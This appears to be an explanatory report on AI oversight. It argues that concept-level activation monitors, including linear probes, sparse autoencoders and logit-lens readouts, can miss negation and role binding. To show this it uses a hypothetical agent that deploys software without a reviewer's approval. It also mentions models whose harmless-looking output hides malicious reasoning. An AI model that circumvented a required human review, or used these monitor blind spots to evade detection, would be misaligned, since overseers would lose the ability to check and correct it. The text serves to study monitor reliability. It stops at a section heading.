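# Negation, Binding and Relational Structure as Blind Spots of Concept-Level Monitors

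## What does a concept-level monitor read?

A concept-level monitor is a program that reads a language model's internal activity while the model runs and reports which concepts are active there, such as "approval" or "deception". AI companies already use monitors that read internal activity to catch misuse, and researchers hope to catch models that plan something their developers have forbidden. Suppose an AI agent works under the rule that a human reviewer must approve every software change, and that it forms one of two plans:

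- "Get the reviewer's approval, then deploy."
- "Deploy without the reviewer's approval."

The first plan obeys the rule and the second circumvents it, but both contain a reviewer, an approval and a deployment. A monitor that outputs only the list "reviewer, approval, deploy" would therefore give the same output for both. Whether this happens in practice depends partly on what the model represents internally and partly on how much of that the monitor extracts.

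### Activations and concept directions

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token position it keeps a vector, a list of typically thousands of numbers, and sends that vector through a stack of layers. Every layer reads the vector and adds its own result to it. This running total is the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one token position is an activation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the step from one layer to the next as

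h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + attention output + MLP output

where h_ℓ is the activation after layer ℓ. Attention brings in information from other token positions. The MLP, a small network inside each layer, transforms the vector at each position separately. In models that generate text, attention draws only on the current and earlier positions. So in "deploy without the reviewer's approval", the activation at "approval" can carry information about "without", while the activation at "without" can contain "approval" only as a guess about what comes next.

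*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) explains that an activation at the first layer holds little more than the identity of its token. At the last layer, the model multiplies the activation by a fixed grid of numbers called the unembedding matrix. This gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, which the model uses to predict the next token. Monitors mostly read activations from the layers in between.

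Many methods for reading those layers assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space. If φ is the direction for "approval", then φ·h measures how strongly the activation h represents approval, and an activation that involves several concepts is roughly the sum of their directions, weighted by strength. This assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis. In its strong version every concept has such a direction, and in its weak version only some do. Barez and colleagues find good support for the weak version, since simple linear methods work for many concepts in many models. They treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation and list counterexamples to the strong version, such as features that spread over several interacting subspaces. A model may therefore have a direction for "approval" without having one for "approval that nobody gave".

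### Linear probes, thresholds and AUROC

The simplest monitor is a linear probe, a classifier that turns an activation into one number:

score = w·h + b

Here w is a list of weights as long as h, and b is a constant. The product w·h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. With a toy activation h = (0.5, −1, 2), weights w = (2, 1, 1.5) and b = −1, the score is 1 − 1 + 3 − 1 = 2. The logistic sigmoid, a standard S-shaped function, converts the score into a probability, in this case 0.88. To train the probe, researchers collect activations from labelled examples, such as deceptive and honest responses, and adjust w and b until the deceptive ones score high and the honest ones low. The trained w is a direction in activation space, so a deception probe amounts to a concept direction learned from examples.

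A response has many tokens, and a monitor usually needs one verdict. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, give the usual recipe, which is to average over the n tokens:

score of the response = (1/n) · (w·h₁ + w·h₂ + … + w·hₙ) + b

Averaging the activations first and then scoring the average gives the same number, because the score is a weighted sum. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) describes standard probes as averaging first.

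Averaging can hide a few high-scoring tokens, though. If ten tokens in a 200-token response score 6 and the other 190 score −1, the average is −0.65, which looks harmless, while the highest token score is 6. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind, where long prompts are common, therefore built probes that keep the highest token scores. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that raises an alarm at the first token whose score passes the limit. This probe is more elaborate than a linear one, with about 350,000 adjustable numbers and a memory of earlier tokens. But it still outputs a single harm score per token, and the output determines whether something is a concept-level monitor. A complicated probe can use relations to compute its score without reporting any of them.

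A monitor flags a response when its score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more bad responses but also flags more good ones, so developers usually fix the rate of false alarms first. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) set the threshold so that its probe would flag 1% of chat responses unrelated to deception, and the probe then caught 95–99% of the deceptive responses in its tests. Even 1% is a lot for a large service, since a million harmless responses would produce 10,000 false alarms.

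A detector's AUROC is the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so researchers can report it without choosing a threshold. Suppose three deceptive responses score 4, 3 and 1, and three honest ones score 2, 0 and −1. The deceptive response scores higher in eight of the nine possible deceptive-honest pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1. An AUROC of 0 means that the detector ranks every pair the wrong way round, so flipping the sign of its scores would make it perfect. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report values between 0.96 and 0.999. These values always depend on the choice of negative examples. A probe that separates plans about deception from recipes and travel tips may have a very high AUROC and still fail to distinguish "with approval" from "without approval".

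### Readouts that list features or words

A linear probe tests for one concept chosen in advance, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns concepts from the activations. It is a small network that converts an activation h into a much longer list of feature strengths z, nearly all of them zero, and rebuilds h from the nonzero ones by adding up their directions. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt activation and the total strength of the active features. The second penalty pushes the network to use few features for each activation. People or other language models then label each feature by looking at the texts on which it is strong. The readout might be "reviewer 3.1, approval 2.4, software release 1.9".

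The logit lens turns a middle-layer activation into a list of words by applying the unembedding matrix to it, as if the model had stopped computing there. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a twelve-layer model processes the sequence A B C A B, and the correct continuation, C, enters the top twenty candidates at layer 6 and ranks first by the end. However, middle layers may not organise information in the format that the unembedding matrix decodes. The tuned lens addresses this with a learned correction for each layer, but the correction is fitted to match the model's final prediction, so the tuned lens tends to show what the model will output and skip the steps leading there. The newer Jacobian lens lists the words that an activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later, on average over contexts.

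All of these lists are bags of concepts. They give the items and their strengths, with no indication of how the items fit together.

### Why developers want such monitors

The main reason to use a probe is cost. The obvious alternative is a second language model that reads everything the first one reads and writes, which can double the cost if the two models are about equally capable. A probe reuses activations the monitored model has already computed. Kramár and colleagues found that their best probes for cyberattack requests performed comparably to classifiers built on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, and Google has since deployed probes of this sort in Gemini. They also tried having the probe classify the clear cases and pass the unclear ones, about 8%, to a language model. This combination had a lower error rate than either part alone, though with wide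 error bars.

Probes are also fast enough to act while the model is still generating. Alfano and colleagues found that running a probe on one extra graphics processor slowed output by 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users. Their probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a language model that read the text, when each could flag at most 5% of harmless sessions. This is notable because probes used alone have usually been less accurate than language-model classifiers.

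A concept-level monitor can also read content that never reaches the output. A model can write a harmless-looking answer that doesn't reflect its internal reasoning, and a monitor that reads only text has no evidence of the mismatch. Gurnee and colleagues found the words "secretly" and "trick" in the internal readout of a model disposed to write malicious code.

### Decoding and intervention

Two kinds of experiment can test what information an activation holds. In a decoding test, researchers try to read a piece of information from the activation, usually by training a probe. If the probe can tell "with approval" from "without approval" on new examples, the information is there. If it fails, the information may be absent or may be in a form that this probe cannot detect. More powerful probes may succeed by computing the answer from loosely related clues. A common check is to train the same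 probe on random labels. If it does nearly as well on those, its success on the real task is little evidence that the activation holds the information.

Decoding leaves open whether the model uses the information. Later layers may simply ignore it. An intervention test changes the activation and watches the model's behaviour. In ablation, researchers remove something. To erase what a probe with weights w reads from an activation h, they subtract the part of h that lies along w:

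h′ = h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w

Afterwards w·h′ is zero, so the probe gives every text the same score. If the model performs worse on a task that needs the information, it was using that information. Barez and colleagues warn that unchanged performance doesn't show the information was unused, because the model may hold a second copy elsewhere.

Activation patching replaces activations instead of removing them as ablation does. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) defines it as overwriting activations in one run of the model with activations saved from a run on a different input. *PatchLens* (2026) gives a simple example. The model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". In a third run, it processes the Colosseum sentence again, but with the activation at one layer and position taken from the Eiffel Tower run.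 If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that activation carried enough information to change the answer, and if it stays at "Rome", the relevant information was somewhere else.

The same design would work for the reviewer. Researchers could save the activation at "approval" from "deploy with the reviewer's approval", insert it into a run on "deploy without the reviewer's approval", and ask the model whether the reviewer agreed. A switch from "no" to "yes" would show that the activation at that word carried the difference between the plans and that the model used it, but not that any given monitor detects it.

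### Negation and polarity

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Negation* (2015) defines negation as a relation between an expression and another whose meaning is in some way opposed to it. "The reviewer did not approve the change" negates "The reviewer approved the change". The two sentences differ in polarity, meaning that one is negated and the other is affirmative. Some opposites are stricter than others. Either "approved" or "not approved" must be true, but "approved" and "rejected" can both be false, for example when the reviewer has not looked yet.

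English has many ways to negate besides "not". *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (Tan and Blanco, 2026) lists 214 negation cues, sorted into single words ("without", "never"), prefixes and suffixes (the "un-" of "unapproved") and longer phrases ("no longer"). It cites an estimate that over 28% of sentences in books contain a negation. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (Petcu, Bhargav and colleagues, 2025) adds words with a built-in negative meaning, such as "refuse", "avoid", "lack" and "fail". For example, "the agent avoids review" means that the agent goes without approval, but it doesn't contain the word "not".

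Verbs that take another verb or clause are especially awkward. "The agent pretended to get approval" normally means that it got none. Nairn, Condoravdi and Karttunen (2006), in *Computing relative polarity for textual inference*, classified such verbs by what they commit the writer to. Applied to approval, their classes give results like these:

| Wording | Did the agent get approval? |
|---|---|
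| It managed to get approval | Yes |
| It forgot to get approval | No |
| It did not forget to get approval | Yes |
| It refused to get approval | No |
| It did not refuse to get approval | Open |

The polarity of "get approval" depends on the whole chain of words above it, so counting negative words will not give the right answers here. Nairn and colleagues compute the polarity step by step from the top of the sentence down.

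### Roles, binding and minimal pairs

A role is a position in a relation, and a filler is whoever or whatever occupies it. In "The model deceives the auditor", the relation is deceiving, the agent (the one who deceives) is the model, and the patient (the one who is deceived) is the auditor. "The auditor deceives the model" has the same relation and the same two fillers, but their roles are swapped. A safety team would treat the first as an emergency, while the second may well be a routine test.

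Binding links a filler to its role, or an attribute to the thing it belongs to. "The reviewer approved the patch and rejected the release" and "The reviewer rejected the patch and approved the release" contain exactly the same words and differ only in binding, but the release may go out only in the second case.

A minimal pair is two inputs that differ only in the property being tested. The two plans at the start are not quite a minimal pair, because they also differ in word order and in the words "get" and "then", and a probe could use one of those differences to tell them apart. "Deploy with the reviewer's approval" and "Deploy without the reviewer's approval" are closer to one. The two sentences about the auditor are a minimal pair for roles.

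The scoring method also matters. Petcu and colleagues test search systems on pairs of queries that differ only in a negation, with one matching document for each query. A system succeeds on a pair only if it ranks the right document first for both queries, which random guessing achieves 25% of the time. A system that ignores the negation ranks the same document first for both queries, so it gets half of the individual rankings right but none of the pairs.

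## Why can obeying and circumventing look the same to a concept-level monitor?

The simplest explanation is that addition ignores order. Suppose an activation is just the sum of the directions for the concepts in a sentence. Then "The model deceives the user" gives model + deceive + user, and "The user deceives the model" gives user + deceive + model, which is the same vector. A monitor that reads this vector receives the same input both times, so it can't score the two sentences differently, however elaborate it is.

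*On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) illustrates the same difficulty with fruit. If a network has separate features for colour and shape, a red apple next to a green pear activates "red", "green", "apple" and "pear", and so does a green apple next to a red pear. Frank Rosenblatt pointed out a simple form of this in 1961, and neuroscientists later named it the superposition catastrophe. Greff and colleagues treat it as part of a wider binding problem, which is that neural networks struggle to combine, flexibly and on the spot, information that is spread across them. They expected networks to need special design features to overcome it.

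One possible repair is to give the network separate concepts for "model as deceiver" and "model as deceived". Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, object that this requires too many concepts. With 10,000 nouns, 1,000 verbs and two roles per verb, the network would need 20 million. The separate concepts would also fail to show that the deceiver in one sentence and the deceived in the other are the same model.

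### What binding adds

*Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (Smolensky, 1990) presents a code that keeps the roles without needing a new concept for every combination. Each role and each filler gets its own vector. The network binds a filler to a role by forming their tensor product (written ⊗), a grid containing every entry of one vector multiplied by every entry of the other. The code for a sentence is the sum of these grids. The order of addition still doesn't matter, but each grid pairs a filler with its role, so the sum preserves who did what.

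Let a stand for the agent role and p for the patient role. The verb is the same in both sentences, so it can stay out of the calculation:

- "The model deceives the user": S₁ = a⊗m + p⊗u
- "The user deceives the model": S₂ = a⊗u + p⊗m

Subtracting and collecting terms gives

S₁ − S₂ = (a − p)⊗(m − u)

The two sentences have the same code only if the two roles have the same vector or the two fillers do.

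A small example shows that a linear probe can use the difference. Take a = (1, 0), p = (0, 1), m = (1, 2) and u = (3, 1). The plain sum m + u is (4, 3) for both sentences. In the product code, S₁ has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 1), while S₂ has the rows (3, 1) and (1, 2). Subtracting S₂ from S₁ gives the rows (−2, 1) and (2, −1). A probe with these four numbers as weights gives S₁ a score of −2 + 2 + 6 − 1 = 5 and S₂ a score of −6 + 1 + 2 − 2 = −5, so any threshold between −5 and 5 separates them.

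A probe can also recover the filler itself. With these role vectors, the agent is the first row of the grid. Smolensky's method works for any role vectors that are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Zhang and McCoy show that this recovery, called unbinding, is a linear operation of the kind a linear probe performs.

They also tested whether real activations resemble such a code. They fitted a tensor product code to the activation at the full stop in sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", using 77 occupations and five verbs. The code accounted for more than 60% of the variance in three language models (Qwen3-8B, OLMo2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B), which is a good fit for such a simple formula. But the subject was always the second word, so the fit alone doesn't show whether the activations encode grammatical role or word position.

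### Negation and the exclusive-or

Negation causes a different problem, because "not" can turn a good plan into a bad one or the reverse. Suppose a reviewer must see every change, and a monitor has two features. The content feature x is 1 if the plan mentions hiding and 0 if it mentions showing. The negation feature n is 1 if the plan contains "not" and 0 otherwise.

| Plan | Content x | Negation n | Circumvents the rule? |
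|---|---|---|---|
| Show the reviewer the change | 0 | 0 | No |
| Do not show the reviewer the change | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Hide the change from the reviewer | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Do not hide the change from the reviewer | 1 | 1 | No |

The last column is the exclusive-or of the two features, meaning it is "yes" when exactly one of them is 1. No weighted sum of the features can reproduce it. Let the score be αx + βn + b and the threshold t. The two circumventing plans score β + b and α + b. Both scores must exceed t, so their sum must exceed 2t. The two obeying plans score b and α + β + b. Both scores must be below t, so their sum must be below 2t. But the two sums are both α + β + 2b, so these conditions contradict each other. A weighted sum can get at most three of the four rows right, for example by flagging every plan that mentions hiding or contains "not".

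Tensor products don't automatically solve this. If the code has one role for the action and another for the polarity and adds the two bindings, the codes for the first and last plans have the same sum as the codes for the middle two, so the proof above still applies. Smolensky notes the same dependence in two-letter strings, where the codes for ax, bx, ay and by can never be linearly independent if each letter is bound to its position. A linear probe on this code can read the action and the polarity separately, but not a verdict that depends on their combination.

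Binding the polarity directly to the action helps distinguish obeying from circumventing. If "show" is coded as +1 and "hide" as −1, and an affirmative plan as +1 and a negated one as −1, the product of the two values is +1 for both obeying plans and −1 for both circumventing ones. A linear probe can easily read that product, but either the model or a more complex probe has to compute it first, because a weighted sum of the separate features can't.

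### The objection from context

The main objection is that a transformer doesn't represent a sentence as a sum of fixed concept vectors. Attention brings in earlier words, so the model may already have done the multiplication by the time a monitor reads the activation. The separate activations at each token position may also help, since Greff and colleagues list attention-based models among the designs that give different objects separate slots.

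A single artificial neuron can do the multiplication. With the 0/1 features in the table, a neuron that outputs x + n − 1 when this is positive, and 0 otherwise, is active only for "do not hide". Subtracting twice its output from x + n gives the exclusive-or. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) gives a construction in which one layer computes the conjunctions of many pairs of features at once, with far fewer neurons than conjunctions. These constructions show that a network could do such computations, but not that training produces networks that do.

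*What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, a LessWrong post, provides some direct evidence from language models. It describes experiments on LLaMA-2-13B in which linear probes could read the exclusive-or of features that had no obvious reason to be combined. In the comments, one reader suggested that the model may compute each feature slightly differently depending on whether the other is present, which would be enough for a probe to pick up. Another pointed out that a model might need an exclusive-or with "not" to handle negation. A third tried a similar experiment on a different model and got above 90% on the separate features but at most 75% on the exclusive-or. The 75% is weak support, since a probe that gets only three of the four rows of the truth table right would score the same.

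Whether a monitor has this blind spot is an empirical question. Later experiments found that language models compute negation and roles to a considerable extent, which makes it more important to know how a monitor turns activations into an alarm.

### Where the relation can get lost

A monitor can miss a relation because the model never computed it. If the model has the same activations for "with approval" and "without approval", no method of reading them can tell the two apart. The model's behaviour should then show the same confusion. For instance, it should do no better than chance when asked whether the reviewer approved.

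The model may also compute the relation, only for the readout to discard it. Averaging over all token positions removes the separation between them, so relational information survives only if the individual activations encode it. A readout that keeps only a few word directions can lose even more. Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) found in *A Bag of Concepts?* that linear probes could distinguish agent from patient with about 98% accuracy from the residual stream, but with only 57–59% accuracy from the part that a few Jacobian-lens words can express.

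Finally, the relation may reach the probe, but training may not have required the probe to use it. Suppose the training examples were all affirmative, such as "show the change" and "hide the change". Then n is always 0, and "mentions hiding" and "circumvents the rule" have identical labels. Training can't distinguish between the two directions, so the probe may learn either one or a mixture. If it learns "mentions hiding", it will be perfect in testing if the test plans are also affirmative, but wrong on every negated plan it is later given.

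These failures need different repairs. Better training examples fix only the last one, and a discarded relation needs a different readout. To find out which failure is present, researchers can train a new probe on minimal pairs, first on the full activations and then on the monitor's own list of concepts. If the probe succeeds on the activations but fails on the list, the readout is discarding the relation. If it succeeds on both, the original probe's training is the likely cause. If it fails on both, the model may not have computed the relation, though a linear probe could also miss a relation stored nonlinearly.

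### The precedent of image-text models

Researchers have already made this kind of diagnosis for CLIP, an image-text model from OpenAI. CLIP uses one encoder to turn an image into a vector and another to turn a caption into a vector. It scores how well they match by cosine similarity, which is the dot product of the two vectors after scaling each to length one. Scoring an activation against a concept direction uses much the same arithmetic.

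*When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (2022) made the problem widely known. CLIP often could not pick the right caption for an image when the alternative had the same words in a different order.

Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, tested negation with 79,000 examples. In one task, a model had to choose among four descriptions that differed in what they affirmed or denied. Most CLIP-type models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, and the best score was 39%. On one set of photographs, CLIP was right 82% of the time when the correct answer was affirmative but only 3% of the time when it was negated. A score that far below chance means CLIP favored the wrong answers. Given a picture of a dog, it tended to prefer "This image does not include a dog", because "dog" matched the picture and "not"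 had almost no effect. Larger versions of the model did no better.

Alhamoud and colleagues blame the encoder. When they plotted the caption vectors in two dimensions, affirmative and negated captions overlapped. But such a plot shows only the directions in which the vectors vary most, so a small, consistent difference can be invisible in it but easy for a probe to find.

In *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026) had a language model negate 4,000 captions in varied wording. They then trained a linear classifier on activations inside CLIP's text encoder. At the fourth layer, it distinguished the original captions from the negated ones with at least 99% accuracy. The classifier detects whether a caption contains a negation, which is easier than identifying what the negation applies to. Still, shifting the activations along the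 classifier's direction raised the share of searches with a correct top result from 44.9% to 54.3%.

Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, found a similar split for binding. CLIP was right 50–56% of the time when choosing between captions like "orange square and blue triangle" and "blue square and orange triangle". Yet linear probes could identify the colour or other attribute of a given object with 95–99% accuracy from the image vector and 99–100% from the caption vector, even for combinations absent from the probes' training data. As a check, they trained encoders to recognise attributes without linking them to objects. Probes on those encoders reached 66% for images and a surprisingly high 85% for text, so the evidence for binding is more convincing for images. A single linear transformation of the caption vectors,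 trained using captions with swapped attributes as wrong answers, recovered much of the lost performance without any change to the encoders.

*Similarity Is Not Logic* (Alshehri, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of where negation gets lost. For the query "no dog", images without dogs should score above images with dogs. CLIP's AUROC on this test was 0.112, close to perfectly inverted, because "a dog" and "no dog" rank images almost identically. The researchers then split each caption vector into a concept part, which the plain caption "a dog" can account for, and a remainder. The remainder alone had an AUROC of 0.68, so the caption vector contains some information about the negation, but the concept part outweighs it. When they amplified the remainder, the AUROC rose from 0.12 to about 0.66.

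This doesn't work for every wording. For "neither a dog nor a cat", the remainder had an AUROC of 0.17, so it favoured images with the unwanted animals, and amplifying it was useless. In that case the problem lies in the encoder as well as the score. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) offers a proof that one vector per caption, compared by cosine similarity, cannot represent negation correctly. But the proof depends on its definition of "correctly", which requires, among other things, that two negated captions be more similar to each other than the two affirmative ones are. A search engine could work without meeting that condition.

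Training on more negated captions has helped less than benchmark scores suggest. Alhamoud and colleagues raised CLIP's multiple-choice accuracy on everyday photographs from 39.2% to 54.4% this way, but a model fine-tuned on their data had an AUROC of only 0.127 when Alshehri and colleagues ran their "no dog" test on it. Their own method leaves the encoders unchanged, measures the evidence p for "dog" and scores the image by 1 − p, which gives an AUROC of 0.887. This is little more than flipping CLIP's ranking, and it requires knowing in advance that the query is negated. A search engine can get that from the user's query, but a monitor would have to infer the polarity of the model's plan before it could apply such a rule to concepts.

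The similarity score can't explain every failure with negation either. *NegVQA* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 image-text models from seven families on two-choice questions and found that they did much worse on negated questions. As model size increased, performance first fell and then rose, so results from small models may be a poor guide to large ones.

CLIP is an imperfect analogy for a monitor. It learns from image captions, which seldom mention what is absent, whereas a language model learns to predict text, and missing a "not" leads to wrong predictions. Developers can also train a monitor's weights on minimal pairs, while CLIP's score is fixed once the encoders have produced their vectors. But CLIP shows that a vector can encode a relation even when the score computed from that vector barely reflects it.

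### What an alarm is worth

A developer might reply that a monitor only has to select plans that deserve a closer look, and that the presence of a concept may be enough for that, even if the monitor can't recognise circumvention. Suppose 10,000 of an AI service's million plans mention approval, and 100 of those circumvent it. If no other plans break the rule, flagging every mention of approval cuts the number of plans people have to review by 99% and raises the share of circumventing plans among those they review from 0.01% to 1%.

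Among the 10,000 plans that mention approval, the value of an alarm depends on how differently the monitor responds to the two kinds. Here are three invented monitors:

| How often the monitor fires | Alarms on the 100 circumventing plans | Alarms on the 9,900 obeying plans | Risk after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of both kinds | 90 | 8,910 | 1% |
| 80% of circumventing, 2% of obeying | 80 | 198 | 29% |
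| 60% of circumventing, 90% of obeying | 60 | 8,910 | 0.7% |

The monitor in the top row fires equally often on obeying and circumventing plans, so an alarm doesn't change the probability of circumvention. An alarm multiplies the odds of circumvention by the alarm rate on circumventing plans divided by the alarm rate on obeying plans. For the middle row this factor is 80/2 = 40, which turns odds of 1 to 99 into 40 to 99, a probability of about 29%. The bottom row would apply if "approval" were more active when the agent intends to get approval, and in that case an alarm slightly lowers the probability of circumvention.

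Selecting by concept also fails when the concept is missing. An agent that plans to "deploy tonight" and never considers the reviewer breaks the rule without activating "approval". Some circumventing plans do contain telltale extra concepts such as "secretly", and a bag-of-concepts monitor can catch those, but it will also raise false alarms on plans like "do not do this secretly".

A developer could compromise by having a language model read only the plans that the probe classifies with low confidence, as Kramár and colleagues did. But a probe that can't distinguish obeying from circumventing could be equally confident about both, so its confidence wouldn't show which plans need reading. The developer would have to send the language model every plan on the topic, all 10,000 in this example. The monitor in the middle row would send only 278, but it would miss 20 of the 100 plans that circumvent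 the rule.

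## How do language models represent negation?

A monitor can separate "with approval" from "without approval" only if the word "without" changes the model's activations consistently. Negation had rather little effect on early language models. Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, found that models such as BERT filled in blanks mostly by association, so they completed a sentence about the Quran with "religious" whether or not it contained "not". Extra training on labelled examples did teach BERT to classify such sentences as true or false, so the architecture could handle negation.

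Newer models react to "not" nearly every time, but they still get many negated questions wrong. In 2026, several groups studied the internals of language models to find out why.

### Suppression and construction

Language models can complete many factual sentences by adding up evidence. In "The Colosseum is in the country of", the words "Colosseum" and "country" each make "Italy" more likely. This doesn't work for "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". "Not" can apply to anything, so by itself it favours no answer, and "amphibian" by itself favours "frog". Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, write the pattern as "X that is not Y" and compare two ways in which a model could combine the words:

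- **Suppression:** the model raises the scores of all animals and then lowers the scores of amphibians.
- **Construction:** the model builds a representation of "not an amphibian", which together with "animal" raises the scores of fitting answers such as "dog".

Construction would help a monitor more than suppression would. It would add a new concept to the list, perhaps "mammal", whereas suppression would only weaken "amphibian".

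Zhou and colleagues wrote 162 questions in four wordings each, which gave 648 negated prompts. They paired each with an affirmative prompt that replaced "not" with "indeed", as in "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a". They tested six open base models, which are trained only to predict text, of roughly 7 billion parameters each. A model was right if it scored the correct answer to a prompt above the answer to the paired prompt. For the negated version of the amphibian prompt, this meant scoring "dog" above "frog". The models were right on 92–97% of the affirmative prompts but only 45–58% of the negated ones, where guessing would give 50%.

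The "not" did affect these models' scores, however. Suppose the score of "dog" minus the score of "frog" is −4 on the affirmative prompt and −1 on the negated one. The model still wrongly answers "frog" to the negated prompt, but the "not" has moved its preference three points towards "dog". Zhou and colleagues call a model sensitive to negation on a pair if its preference moves in this direction at all. By that weak standard, the six models were sensitive on 95–98% of pairs.

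### Shortcut attention

Zhou and colleagues attribute many of the wrong answers to attention in the later layers. "Amphibian" and "frog" often occur together, and some attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer) promote "frog" at the last token regardless of the "not".

To test this, the researchers restricted the last token's attention, from a chosen layer onwards, to itself and the first token of the prompt, a start marker that carries no information. Those two positions already receive 64–80% of the last token's attention on average, so the intervention is milder than it sounds. Accuracy on negated prompts rose from 50.5% to 67.8% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 45.2% to 65.9% in Mistral 7B. The other four models ended up at 64–69%. Accuracy on affirmative prompts stayed close to normal.

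The gains are probably slightly overstated, since the researchers picked the best layer for each model using the same prompts they used to measure the gains. The models still got about a third of the negated prompts wrong, so shortcut attention is only part of the problem. But the experiment shows that a model can contain better information about a negation than its answer reflects. A monitor that reads the middle layers might therefore detect a negation that the model later mishandles.

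### From "not" to the answer

To find out where the information about "not" goes, the researchers first looked at the activation at Y, the word "amphibian" in the example. They reduced the activations to two dimensions and fitted a linear classifier to separate negated prompts from affirmative ones. The classifier was almost perfect by layer 4, so attention had copied something about "not" to the position of "amphibian" very early.

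That result doesn't show that the model had combined "not" with "amphibian", because the classifier only had to distinguish "not" from "indeed". Zhou and colleagues consider it plausible that the activation at this stage is a plain sum of "not" and "amphibian".

The combination seems to happen in the middle layers. When the researchers disabled attention at the last token in a small window of layers, accuracy on negated prompts dropped sharply for windows around layer 14 of Llama's 32 layers. Around layer 17, the same intervention raised accuracy, which fits the shortcut explanation. The researchers also replaced the attention output at the last token with the output from the affirmative run, and the results again suggested the middle layers. Mistral showed a similar pattern.

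Zhou and colleagues applied the logit lens to the output of this attention to see what it was bringing to the last token. The promoted words included "solid" for "not gas", "America" for "not in Asia", and "inland" for "not located near the ocean". A language model then checked the ten most promoted words in each of layers 10 to 18 for the whole dataset, and found at least one word related to "not Y" in over 80% of examples. It also checked the ten words that the attention output pushed down the most, and found words related to Y in over 30% of examples, such as "Europeans" for "Europe". They conclude that models use both methods but rely more on construction.

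The 80% figure is less reliable than the layer 14 result. Nine layers with ten words each give 90 chances per example to find a match, and the judge was told to use a loose standard that accepted "commercial" and "remaining" as signs of "not biodegradable". Running the same check on the affirmative prompts would show how many matches arise by chance. The comparison with suppression may also be uneven, because many more words are incompatible with Y than are closely related to it.

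In the later layers, MLPs turn the result into an answer. Zhou and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to break the output of these MLPs into features. For "operating systems that are not open source", they found a feature that promotes "Windows" and ".exe". They checked 20 examples by hand and found such features in eight. In the other 12, either the features were uninterpretable or the relevant signal was in the part of the output that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. A monitor built on these features would thus have missed the constructed concept in most of these examples.

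*Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study of a much smaller model, also points to the middle layers. It used 12,000 sentence pairs and traced most of the effect of negation in GPT-2 Small to a few attention heads in layers 4 to 6 of 12. The role of those heads is less clear. Disabling them raised the study's negation score on sentences built from templates but lowered it very slightly, from 0.762 to 0.755, on a separate set of sentence pairs. The score is hard to interpret because it counts a model as failing when adding "not" makes the same word less likely. If that word is the affirmative answer, a model that handles negation correctly should make it less likely.

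### A shared negation direction

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, emphasize suppression more. They took questions about facts, fictional worlds and images from six existing datasets and used rules to insert "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". One of the resulting 105,048 pairs is "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" Any city other than Madrid would be a good answer to the negated question.

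They then counted how often a model that had answered the original question correctly gave the same answer to the negated one. Across eight models, this happened in 37–71% of cases. Llama 3.1 8B repeated its answer most often, but GPT-5.6 Luna still did so in 52% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 40%. When the models did change their answer, the new answer was nearly always of the right kind, such as a city for a question about capitals.

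For each pair where a model successfully changed its answer, Yoon and colleagues subtracted the activation at the final prompt token of the original question from the activation at the same place in the negated question. They averaged these differences to get a direction d:

d = average of (h_negated − h_original)

At layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B, the individual differences produced by "not" had an average cosine similarity of 0.853 with d, where 1 would mean identical directions. The model therefore represents negation in much the same way at this layer whether the question concerns capitals, sports or colours.

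The researchers then subtracted d from the activation in the negated run and let the model continue. At the most effective layer, this brought the original answer back in up to 48.6% of cases, so the model uses the direction as well as having it. In the other models the effect was less impressive. The researchers also reported results at one fixed layer per model, with and without the subtraction:

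| Model | Original answer without subtraction | Original answer with subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 13.8% | 40.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.6% | 41.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.6% | 19.7% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 1.1% | 11.6% |

The table understates what the subtraction can do in Llama and Qwen because the layers used for them were not their best ones. Still, a monitor that looks for a negation direction would have to find the right layer separately for each model. Because the direction is shared across questions, it can reveal that the model is processing a negation but gives little information about what is being negated.

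### Three mechanisms behind a changed answer

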